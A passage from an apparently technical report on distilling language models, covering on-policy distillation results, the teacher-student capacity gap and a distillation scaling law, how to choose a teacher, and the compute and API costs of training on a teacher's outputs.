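| 0.6B, direct answers | 4.8% → 32.8% | 51.2% → 59.3% |

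The researchers emphasise that no student's single attempt after distillation did as well as its many attempts before. This is weak evidence, because one attempt would have to improve enormously to beat 48. Better evidence is that problems the student had never solved before distillation supplied at most an eighth of the improvement in single attempts. Reach, which counts problems solved at least once, changed by several points, but it fell for two of the six students in the table. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter student with long reasoning, which solved 12 of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME at least once before distillation and 21 after.

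The same students failed to learn when to stop. The smallest one ended its reasoning in about 58% of its training answers over the first five steps of distillation, but in only 11% over the next five. The rest ran on until they hit the length limit. The teacher rewarded stopping only where the student had already stopped, and along a typical runaway answer it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million, so training did not push the student to end answers that had gone on too long. Many of these answers had already reached the solution, as the correct value appeared in 24% of the smallest student's unfinished answers, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

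The *Qwen3 Technical Report* had been more optimistic about extending the range of problems a student can solve. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written text and was then trained further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt scores but not the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised that share from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME. Tang and Yang cite this as evidence that distillation can expand what a student is able to do. But each exam has 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per exam, which is weak evidence.

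A larger comparison, *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight student-teacher pairs with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Single-attempt scores improved in all eight pairs, but scores over many attempts rose in five and fell in three, all in maths. In one of those three, the student's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose by 7.8 points while its score over 1,024 attempts fell by 16.7 points, or five problems.

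Distillation can raise a student's average success rate on a single attempt while making it less likely to solve some problems over many attempts. Suppose it raises the student's success rate on one problem from 50% to 70% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. The average for a single attempt rises from about 26% to 35%. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the student was almost certain to solve both before distillation, but afterwards it has only a 64% chance of solving the second. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem, because an update that helps with one problem also changes parameters the student uses for others.

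Their results on factual questions seem to contradict Tang and Yang, but the disagreement may be small. Single-attempt scores on facts rose by only about one point. Reach, which counts a question as solved if any of 1,024 answers is correct, rose by almost nine points, but it can rise just because the student's guesses have become more varied.

Tang and Yang's invented task provides the best evidence that distillation can extend a student's abilities. Before distillation, their 4-billion-parameter student solved 1.5% of branching trees even with 32 attempts. Afterwards, the four students averaged 88% on unseen tree shapes with the same number of attempts. This was an easy case, because the students already knew every table and only had to learn one way of ordering the steps. Competition maths requires many skills, and a student may be missing several of them.

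What a student picks up also depends on its earlier training. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model got worse at maths within 100 steps of on-policy distillation. The teacher pushed it to reason for longer before answering, which it wasn't able to do. At points where the student could either answer or carry on, carrying on led to a correct answer 29% of the time after 20 training steps, but only 8% of the time after 100. The teacher, continuing from the same points, succeeded 60% of the time. When the student first trained on solutions written by the teacher, its success over up to 32 attempts was higher after on-policy distillation than after more training on written solutions alone.

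### Teachers that get the answer wrong

If a student learned mainly from correct solutions, a teacher would be most useful on problems the teacher could solve. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested this in maths in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026). They gave each of two small students two teachers, one with additional reinforcement learning and one without. For each pair of teachers, they chose 7,000 problems that both could solve and 7,000 that both got wrong, and ran on-policy distillation on each set separately. The table shows the change in the student's average score, in percentage points, over six competition tests.

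| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model | The same model after more reinforcement learning | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model | Its 7B sibling | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B after more reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

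The further-trained teachers helped about as much on problems they got wrong as on problems they got right. The other two teachers hardly helped, even when they had solved every problem. The slightly larger gains from the failed problems may be noise. The researchers labelled each problem from a single attempt, so the teachers could probably have solved some of the failed ones on another try. Labelling from a single attempt doesn't explain why solving the problems gave the other two teachers no advantage.

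Correctness may matter so little because the teacher only judges the student's text and never writes a solution. A model can judge well whether a step is sensible, or whether to stop and check, even if it would get the problem wrong. Hong and colleagues found something similar when they looked at where teachers corrected the student most strongly. Teachers trained with reinforcement learning did so mainly at the beginnings of sentences and on moves that manage the reasoning. Larger teachers without that training did so more on technical content such as numbers and mathematical facts.

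Yang and colleagues suggest that part of what the student learns is when to consider several ways forward in a solution and when to simply carry on. To test this, they built an artificial teacher that kept the student's own ranking of possible next tokens but was as uncertain at each point as the further-trained teacher. Because the ranking was already the student's own, any gain had to come from the pattern of uncertainty. After 100 steps the student had gained 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 from the real teacher. The pattern therefore seems to account for part of the effect, and the teacher's choice of tokens for much of the rest.

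These experiments covered only maths, with students of under 2 billion parameters and teachers of at most 8 billion. They also provide little evidence about training on text that the teacher wrote, where the student also learns to copy the teacher's wrong solutions. Still, in the first row of the table, the most useful teacher for DeepSeek's small model was that same model after more reinforcement learning. A developer could produce such a teacher without access to a rival's model or any other stronger one.

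## Why the strongest teacher can be the wrong one for a small student

As the teacher gets stronger, a small student improves up to a point, then levels off and may get worse. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. It can make small models less dependent on frontier models, because a developer whose student learns best from a mid-sized teacher doesn't need access to the strongest one.

Researchers first noticed the capacity gap in image recognition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, found it in BERT, a family of language models from Google. The large version of BERT scored 88.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the smaller base version scored 86.7. Switching from the base teacher to the large one raised a six-layer student's score from 84.5 to 85.1, but lowered a four-layer student's score from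 83.4 to 83.2 and a three-layer student's from 82.5 to 82.0. These losses are small, but the larger teacher also lowered scores with four other compression methods, by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

The researchers explained the reversal with an upper limit on the student's error. The limit includes the teacher's error, which falls as the teacher gets bigger, and the student's error in imitating the teacher, which rises as the gap between them widens. This limit shows only that a bigger teacher could make the student worse.

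### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple, turned this trade-off into an equation that predicts the student's loss. The loss is the average next-token loss on ordinary text, so lower is better. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%. The equation is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\,\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\,\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

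Here $L_S$ is the student's loss after distillation and $L_T$ is the teacher's. Everything after the plus sign is the mimicry term, the extra loss from the student imitating the teacher imperfectly. The other letters, except $\tilde{L}_S$, $N_S$ and $D_S$, are positive constants the researchers fitted to their results.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters ($N_S$) or trains on more tokens ($D_S$), so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher exactly. The fraction $1/L_T^{\,c_0}$ grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to copy.

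The middle bracket compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. While the teacher's loss is well above $d_1\tilde{L}_S$, the bracket shrinks the mimicry term towards zero and the student ends up close to its teacher. As the teacher's loss falls below that level, the bracket rises towards 1 and no longer shrinks the mimicry term, so the student can end up further behind its teacher.

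A stronger teacher improves the student only if the teacher's loss falls by more than the mimicry term rises. In an invented example, if the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 and the mimicry term rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the student's loss falls from 2.65 to 2.55. If a still better teacher has a loss of 2.2 but the mimicry term rises to 0.40, the student's loss goes back up to 2.60, so the middle teacher is the best of the three for this student.

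Busbridge and colleagues measured the divergence between student and teacher directly and found that it grew with the teacher's ability in every case. Presumably a better teacher's probabilities depend on finer distinctions in the text, some of which a small student can't make. They also reproduced the capacity gap in much simpler models trained on artificial data, so the gap isn't unique to language.

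The models in these experiments had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of runs, six teachers each taught students of many sizes. In another, students of fixed size learned from teachers trained with the same amount of compute, split differently between model size and training text. The student's loss followed one smooth curve when plotted against the teacher's loss, whatever the teacher's size. A large teacher trained briefly and a smaller one trained for longer therefore produce equally good students if their losses are equal. The capacity gap is a difference in how well the two models predict text, and size matters only because it affects that.

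The equation's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. At a loss of 2.5, a 1% error is 0.025, so the equation is better at showing the general trend than at separating two similar teachers. Some students also ended up with a lower loss than their teacher, which the equation can't reproduce because its mimicry term is always positive.

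The law is accurate, but the researchers tested it under narrow conditions. All the models shared one design and trained on a single collection of English web text, and the students learned to match the teacher's full probabilities. The law predicts pretraining loss, so it doesn't directly cover exam scores. It also doesn't directly cover students that learn from reasoning traces.

Under the law, the best teacher's loss also falls steadily as the student grows, for a fixed amount of training text and ignoring the cost of running the teacher. The capacity gap is therefore mainly a problem for small students. If the same pattern holds at much larger sizes, a follower building a model about as large as its rivals' flagships would still want a very strong teacher.

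### The earlier rule of 2.5

In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier, seemingly simpler rule that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They took ten small language models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, cut each one down to several smaller sizes, and trained the smaller versions to imitate the original. When they looked for the best teacher for each student size, they found that the best teacher's size increased with the student's size in an almost exactly straight line.

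The group then tested the rule on larger models. The rule predicted that a 3-billion-parameter student should learn best from a teacher of about 7 billion parameters. A student taught by Meta's LLaMA2-7B did better than one taught by LLaMA2-13B, even though LLaMA2-13B itself scored higher than LLaMA2-7B. The students scored 28.5% and 26.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely beating the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions. The gap was clearer on DROP, a reading test, where the LLaMA2-7B student scored 22.5 and the LLaMA2-13B student scored 18.9.

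In these experiments, though, the student was always a copy of its teacher with some parameters removed. Larger teachers had to lose more parameters, so the results reflect both the difficulty of imitating a strong model and the extra damage from that removal.

Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case of their law. It holds when every teacher was trained on the amount of text that makes best use of its computing budget, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, because size then determines loss. Many released models were trained on much more text per parameter. LLaMA2-7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 300 per parameter, so its size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to imitate.

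### One teacher, smaller and smaller students

The law also predicts that a smaller student will end up further behind the same teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for students of different sizes that learned from R1. The four below are Qwen models from Alibaba, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
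|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 71.5 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 62.1 | 94.3 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | 59.1 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| 7B student | 49.1 | 92.8 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 33.8 | 83.9 | 28.9 | 16.9 |

Between the teacher and the smallest student, scores fall by 38 points on GPQA, 13 on MATH-500 and 51 on AIME. The drop on MATH-500 is smaller because many of its problems are easy enough for a small model. This smaller drop isn't good evidence that mathematical reasoning fits into a small model and scientific knowledge doesn't, since the largest drop is on AIME, which is also a maths test.

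There is still some sign that small students lose more in science than in math. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the smallest student's margin above that is only about a fifth of R1's. On AIME, where guessing scores almost nothing, its margin is more than a third of R1's. A 70-billion-parameter student built on a Meta model also beat the 32-billion-parameter one on GPQA, by 65.2 to 62.1, but not on AIME. This may be because small students have less room for facts.

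Models of these sizes can score higher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the full OpenThoughts 3 dataset, and it scored 53.7% on GPQA. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 33.2% in the same tests, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, so how a test is run can matter as much as the size of the student. DeepSeek's student had also started from a base model specialised in maths, which may have hurt its science scores.

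Every student here had the same teacher, so the table can't show whether R1 was too strong for the smallest of them. Testing that requires experiments that change the teacher and keep the student fixed.

### Does the effect hold for reasoning models?

While building their dataset, Guha and colleagues generated 31,600 examples with each of three teachers and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student on each set. When trained on maths problems, the student averaged 44.2 across eight tests with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher, 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The order was the same for programming problems. R1 is stronger than QwQ-32B on several of these tests and beat it by 23% on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. The team used QwQ-32B as the teacher for the final dataset.

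Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, found a similar pattern with a much larger student and far more data. They collected correct answers to the same 1.89 million questions from three teachers and trained a 32-billion-parameter student on each set. The student scored 84.3% on the 2024 AIME with AM-Thinking-v1 as the teacher, 79.4% with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 70.9% with R1. AM-Thinking-v1 has only 32 billion parameters, and it is the researchers' own model, so they had an interest in the result. Its traces were about as long as R1's on average but were easier for a separate language model to predict.

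*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 maths problems and fine-tuned five students on each teacher's solutions, repeating the whole process three times. The table shows average scores on four maths tests for eight of the teachers and three of the students, all from the Qwen family.

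| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 14B student | 7B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
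| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 18.2 |

R1's results are consistent with a capacity gap. It was within half a point of the best teacher for the largest student, but more than four points behind for the two smaller ones. However, teacher ability explains only part of the results, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same as Qwen3-4B-Thinking but produced much worse students at every size. The researchers suggest that it is harder for students to learn unfamiliar ways of reasoning from distant model families.

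This differs from the Apple results, where only the teacher's loss mattered. The Apple models shared a design and training data, so they differed mainly in how well they had learned. Teachers from different companies also differ in style, and a student that learns from their text has to learn that style too.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in on-policy distillation. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, and the four teachers had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with or without extra reinforcement learning. The most capable teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, was the least effective. It averaged 65.4 on seven maths tests, and its student averaged 26.7. The smaller model with reinforcement learning averaged 50.2, but its student averaged 28.1. The size of the failure is uncertain,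 because the researchers describe the strongest teacher's student as stuck near 2% on the 2025 AIME, while their full results give it 9.4% to 13.5%, depending on the training settings.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the strongest teacher's token-by-token rewards favored wrong answers. When they compared the average rewards for the student's correct and wrong answers, the wrong ones kept earning more with the strongest teacher. With the smaller reinforcement-learning teacher, this happened only early in training.

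When the researchers replaced the base student with an already fine-tuned version, the strongest teacher was no longer the worst. Its student scored 37.5% on the 2025 AIME, and the smaller teacher's student scored 32.5%. On three other competition tests, the two students were within two points of each other, and the smaller teacher's student did better on one. The student's size hadn't changed, so some of what looks like a capacity gap must come from how well prepared the student is.

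### The case for the stronger teacher

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase argue in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) that the effect matters less in practice than earlier work implied. They re-ran experiments from a 2025 study by Yuetai Li and colleagues and found that distillation had usually made the students worse than before. When that happens, comparing two teachers mostly shows which one did less damage. The 2025 study had also kept only the problems that both teachers could solve, which removed one of the main advantages of a stronger teacher.

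For their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. They used teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and trained each student on all of its teacher's correct outputs. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those, the smaller teacher still produced better students at the smallest student sizes.

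The capacity gap appeared on eight of the eleven tasks, so the experiment hardly shows that it is rare. The researchers advise preferring the stronger teacher when the teachers differ widely in ability. They point to two tasks with such a difference, closing sequences of brackets and sorting words, where the stronger teacher's students did as well or better. They ran most of the experiments once, on small test sets.

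They also found that the stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from solving more problems, and much less from better reasoning. When they restricted both teachers to the same problems, the students did worse overall. A developer may therefore be able to close part of the gap by collecting more correct answers from a weaker teacher, but this won't help on problems the weaker teacher never solves.

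### How much the remedies recover

Developers have tried several ways to make a strong teacher more useful to a small student. One is to have the strong model teach a mid-sized one, which then teaches the student. Another is to make the student easier to teach. In their BERT work, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the student's layers several alternative blocks of parameters and ran only one block per token, so the student could store more without needing much more compute to run.

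A third approach changes the teacher during training. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sorted problems from easy to hard, then used a weaker teacher for the easy half and a stronger one for the hard half. They did this because the best teacher seemed to vary with difficulty. A 0.5-billion-parameter student learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher on easy problems and more from a 7-billion-parameter teacher on hard ones, though the differences were less than a point.

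For on-policy distillation, Wang and colleagues set upper and lower limits on each token's reward so that a few extreme disagreements with the teacher couldn't dominate training. The table compares each remedy with ordinary distillation from the stronger teacher.

| Remedy | Student and test | Without remedy | With remedy | Strong teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate teacher | Four-layer BERT student, GLUE | 83.2 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
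| Extra parameters in the student | Four-layer BERT student, GLUE | 83.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Staged teachers and sorted problems | 0.5B, school maths (GSM8K) | 44.6 | 48.5 | 94.9 |
| Staged teachers and sorted problems | 3B, competition maths (MATH) | 54.6 | 56.6 | 69.0 |
| Limits on token rewards | 1.7B base model, seven maths tests | 26.7 | 28.1 | 65.4 |

All of these gains are small compared with the remaining gap between student and teacher. The gains from staging also depended on matching the teachers to the problems. On GSM8K, changing teachers without sorting the problems raised the score to only 46.0, and giving the strong teacher the easy problems and the weak teacher the hard ones raised it to only 45.1. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the stronger teacher alone was barely worse than the weaker one, so staging mostly improved on ordinary distillation and had little loss from the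 stronger teacher to make up for.

The evidence is weakest for shorter reasoning traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared two teachers of the same size, one that wrote short solutions and one that wrote long ones. The short solutions produced better small students on only two of the ten tasks where distillation helped. They also re-examined an earlier remedy for the capacity gap and found that it seemed to work largely because its settings updated the student's parameters fewer times and so did less damage.

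### Choosing a teacher

A developer can train a student on a sample from each candidate teacher and compare the results, as Guha and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues offer a test that needs no training. The developer runs the student on a sample of each teacher's traces and records two numbers for every token. These are the token's rank in the student's list of probabilities, with 1 the most likely, and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. The teacher's score is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better.

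A low score means the student wouldn't usually have written the text but still rates it as plausible. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and ranks it second, the token's surprisal is 2.3 and the ratio of rank to surprisal is 2 divided by 2.3, or about 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.1% and a rank of 50 has a ratio of about 7. The student might learn a lot from either token, but the first is much closer to what it already does.

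Surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the student finds a teacher's traces, is a poor guide on its own. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 47.6 after training on the most predictable traces, from Mistral's Magistral-Small, and 42.7 after training on the least predictable, from GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-8B's traces were in between, but they produced the best student, at 52.0, and also had the best score on the new test. Across all five students, the rank correlation between scores on the new test and results after training averaged 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers tested this mainly on maths, with students of up to 14 billion parameters.

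The test needs only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities, so it works for a closed teacher if the provider shows full reasoning traces. Developers using on-policy distillation can also check, as Wang and colleagues did, whether the teacher gives higher rewards to the student's correct answers than to its wrong ones. In either case, Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend measuring the student before distillation, because a student that already performs well may do best without a teacher.

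## When learning from a teacher is cheaper than training alone

Distillation saves a developer a lot of computing when somebody else has already trained the teacher. If the developer has to train its own teacher and will use it for only one student, training the student directly takes less computing. Published estimates put the saving anywhere from about 25% to more than 99.9%, mainly because researchers differ in what they include.

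### Counting the computation

Researchers measure computing in operations, single additions or multiplications of numbers. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read one token. Training on a token costs about three times as much, because the software then has to work backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter. Busbridge and colleagues estimate the cost of distillation as

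$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

$F(N)$ is the number of operations a model with $N$ parameters needs to read one token, which is about $2N$. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens, and the teacher has $N_T$ parameters and trained on $D_T$ tokens. The three terms are the operations needed to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's text to get the teacher's probabilities, and to train the teacher.

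Suppose a 7-billion-parameter student learns from a 70-billion-parameter teacher on 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes 3 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 billion operations, or 4.2 × 10²¹. Running the teacher on those tokens takes 1.4 × 10²² operations. If the teacher was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, its training took 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

Busbridge and colleagues consider four scenarios, which differ in how much of the teacher's computation the developer has to do. The last column of the table shows how much text the same student could train on without a teacher, using the same number of operations.

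| What the developer pays for | Typical situation | Operations | Tokens of direct training for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student only | Someone has already stored the teacher's probabilities | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 100 billion |
| The student and running the teacher | The teacher already exists | 1.8 × 10²² | 430 billion |
| The student and training the teacher | Many students will reuse the stored probabilities | 5.9 × 10²³ | 14.1 trillion |
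| Everything | One teacher, trained for one student | 6.1 × 10²³ | 14.4 trillion |

A developer that pays only to train the student pays 0.7% of the full cost of training the teacher, running it and training the student. One that downloads an open-weight teacher and also pays to run it pays 3%. The remaining 97% is the cost of training the teacher, which the teacher's owner has to recover from someone else.

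A company with several products can spread the compute used to train a teacher across them. If ten students of this size learned from the same teacher, each one's share of the total compute would be about 7.7 × 10²² operations, an eighth of what it would be if the teacher were trained for one student. The same compute could train a student directly on 1.8 trillion tokens, so sharing a teacher doesn't necessarily save compute.

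### When distillation beats direct training

Busbridge and colleagues used their equation for the student's loss to find the best student that each budget could produce in each scenario. When they did not count the teacher's training towards the budget, distillation gave better students on small and medium budgets. When they did count it, direct training always did at least as well. They had expected this, because direct training already optimises the student for the task, and training a teacher first uses up part of the budget.

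Direct training also catches up with distillation if the budget is large enough, even if the teacher is free. Distillation changes how quickly a model learns, but not what a model of its size can represent. With unlimited text, direct training reaches the lowest loss possible at that size, while distillation does so only with an ideal teacher. Direct training needs a larger budget to catch up when the model is larger, so a developer building a large model benefits from a teacher over a wider range of budgets.

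The savings before that point are moderate. The researchers report that distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute of direct training, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2 takes about half. They attribute these figures to the scenario that counts all the compute, but they also find that distillation never saves compute in that scenario. The figures probably belong to the scenario that counts only training the student and running the teacher.

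Distillation takes more compute than direct training when the student is close to the lowest loss its size allows. The researchers suggest starting with a teacher and switching to direct training later, but they did not test this.

The best kind of teacher also depends on whether the developer has to train it. If the teacher already exists and the developer only has to run it, the best choice is a fairly small model trained on an enormous amount of text, because a small model takes less compute to run. In the calculations, the best amount of text was always the maximum allowed, 10¹⁷ tokens, which is far more than exists. If the developer has to train the teacher but can store its probabilities, the usual 20 or so training tokens per parameter is best.

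The researchers expect their broad findings to hold when students train on text the teacher generated instead of its probabilities, but they did not test that. The developer's alternatives also differ in that case. Reasoning traces are hard to get from more web pages, so the realistic alternative is usually reinforcement learning or paid human work.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, compares some of these costs for agents. The student starts a task, the teacher takes over at a random point for a few steps, and the student trains on those steps. On multi-step questions that required search, reinforcement learning cost roughly four to six times as much as this method to reach the same accuracy. In a text-based household simulation, the method did better after 0.67 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, than on-policy distillation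 did after 9.9 hours. The experiments are small and leave out the cost of training the teacher, but they suggest that learning by trial and error can cost several times as much as learning from an existing teacher.

### The 2,000-fold saving

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, by Wani, Page and colleagues at Lenovo (2026), reports the largest published saving in compute. It estimates that Alibaba needed 1.26 million H100-hours to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and that DeepSeek needed 622 hours to train its distilled version. The paper concludes that distillation was more than 2,000 times as efficient.

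However, DeepSeek's version is Qwen3-8B with further training, so it also needed the 1.26 million hours Alibaba used to train the base model. Distillation added about 0.05% to those hours and saved none of them. The 622 hours also exclude the teacher's training, which took 3.8 million hours according to the researchers' table of models.

Two of their assumptions are also doubtful, although the errors partly cancel. They counted all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts R1's active parameters at 37 billion. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the same kind of compute formula but counts only active parameters for such teachers. Wani and colleagues also assumed 750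 tokens per example, while Epoch AI's figure is about 5,000. With both changes, the estimate for distillation falls from 622 hours to about 360.

| Cost of the distilled 8-billion-parameter model | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3,800,000 |
| Pretraining the student's base model | 1,263,000 |
| Teacher writes 4 billion tokens | about 220 |
| Student trains on them | about 140 |

Even the corrected 220 hours for writing is probably too low, because the formula assumes that writing a token takes no more compute than reading one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports that major providers charge four to five times as much for output as for input. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) notes that in machine translation, where the teacher often develops several candidate translations at once, writing the training text can take most of distillation's compute.

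The results of those few hundred hours were mixed. DeepSeek's version scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 76% for Alibaba's, a difference of three problems. On GPQA it scored 61.1%, slightly below Alibaba's 62%. Alibaba's version had probably learned from a teacher's text too.

The 622 hours are a reasonable rough estimate of the extra hours needed by a developer that already has both models. The figure isn't comparable to the hours needed to train a model from scratch.

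### What harvested text costs

A developer that collects a closed model's outputs pays the provider for each token instead of paying for chips to run the teacher. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $40 per million output tokens for their flagships, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

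The table applies the two peak prices to datasets of different sizes, assuming every token is an output token. The million-prompt row assumes 8,000 tokens per answer, roughly as in OpenThoughts 3. The last row uses Interconnects' estimate of how much text two Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected from Claude, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Dataset | Tokens | Cost at the flagship price (thousands of dollars) | Cost at DeepSeek's price (thousands of dollars) |
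|---|---|---|---|
| R1's traces for its small students | 4 billion | 160 | 16 |
| A million prompts with full reasoning | 8 billion | 320 | 32 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | 800 | 79 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, from Claude | 150–400 billion | 6,000–16,000 | 600–1,600 |

OpenAI takes 40% off requests that can wait up to eight hours, which would cut the cost of the million-prompt dataset to $192,000. Anthropic hasn't confirmed whether the accounts it accused used the API, the chat app or its coding tool, and someone paying for flat subscriptions might spend much less than the amounts in the table.

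The bill can also be higher because the developer pays for answers it throws away. If half the answers are wrong, each correct one costs twice as much. If the provider hides the reasoning but charges for it, the developer also pays for tokens it can't train on.

Agent records also cost more because an agent makes many calls to the model, and each call includes the whole history so far. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* adds up the cost of new input, input the provider has already processed and stored (cached input), and output, each at its own price. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model. At Anthropic's prices, the output costs $1.00, new input $0.39 and cached input $0.24, ignoring any charge for storing the cached input. Without caching, the input alone would cost $9.80.

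A developer can save money by having the teacher take over for a few steps instead of demonstrating the whole task. On a set of command-line coding tasks, this produced a better student than complete demonstrations did and cut spending on the teacher by 83%. It works with closed models because it needs only the teacher's text.

Training on the collected text is cheap by comparison. A 7-billion-parameter student needs about 250 H100-hours to train on 8 billion tokens, by the same arithmetic Wani and colleagues used. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs less than $1,000.

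Pretraining costs far more. Wani and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, at 2.49 million hours, or about $7.5 million at the same rate. The million-prompt dataset would cost about 4% of that, even at the flagship price. A follower that can afford to pretrain a large model can therefore easily afford a dataset of this size from a frontier model, if it can get access.

Access to computing may be a bigger reason than money to buy outputs. Interconnects describes API access as a way to get more computing when chips are scarce. A developer can pay for tokens as needed, whereas a large cluster requires a very large commitment in advance. The Interconnects author's team used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits, to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3, and could not have afforded the equivalent in chips.

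### How much of a computing gap distillation closes

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' computing power could keep up. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it.

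Models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pretraining compute than models trained without a teacher to reach a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The difference between the two tests is a reason to doubt that either figure reflects general ability.

Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which did better on several tests than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the tokens needed. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from and only somewhat worse. But a reduction in parameters is hard to convert into a reduction in training compute, and neither is the same as a reduction in tokens.

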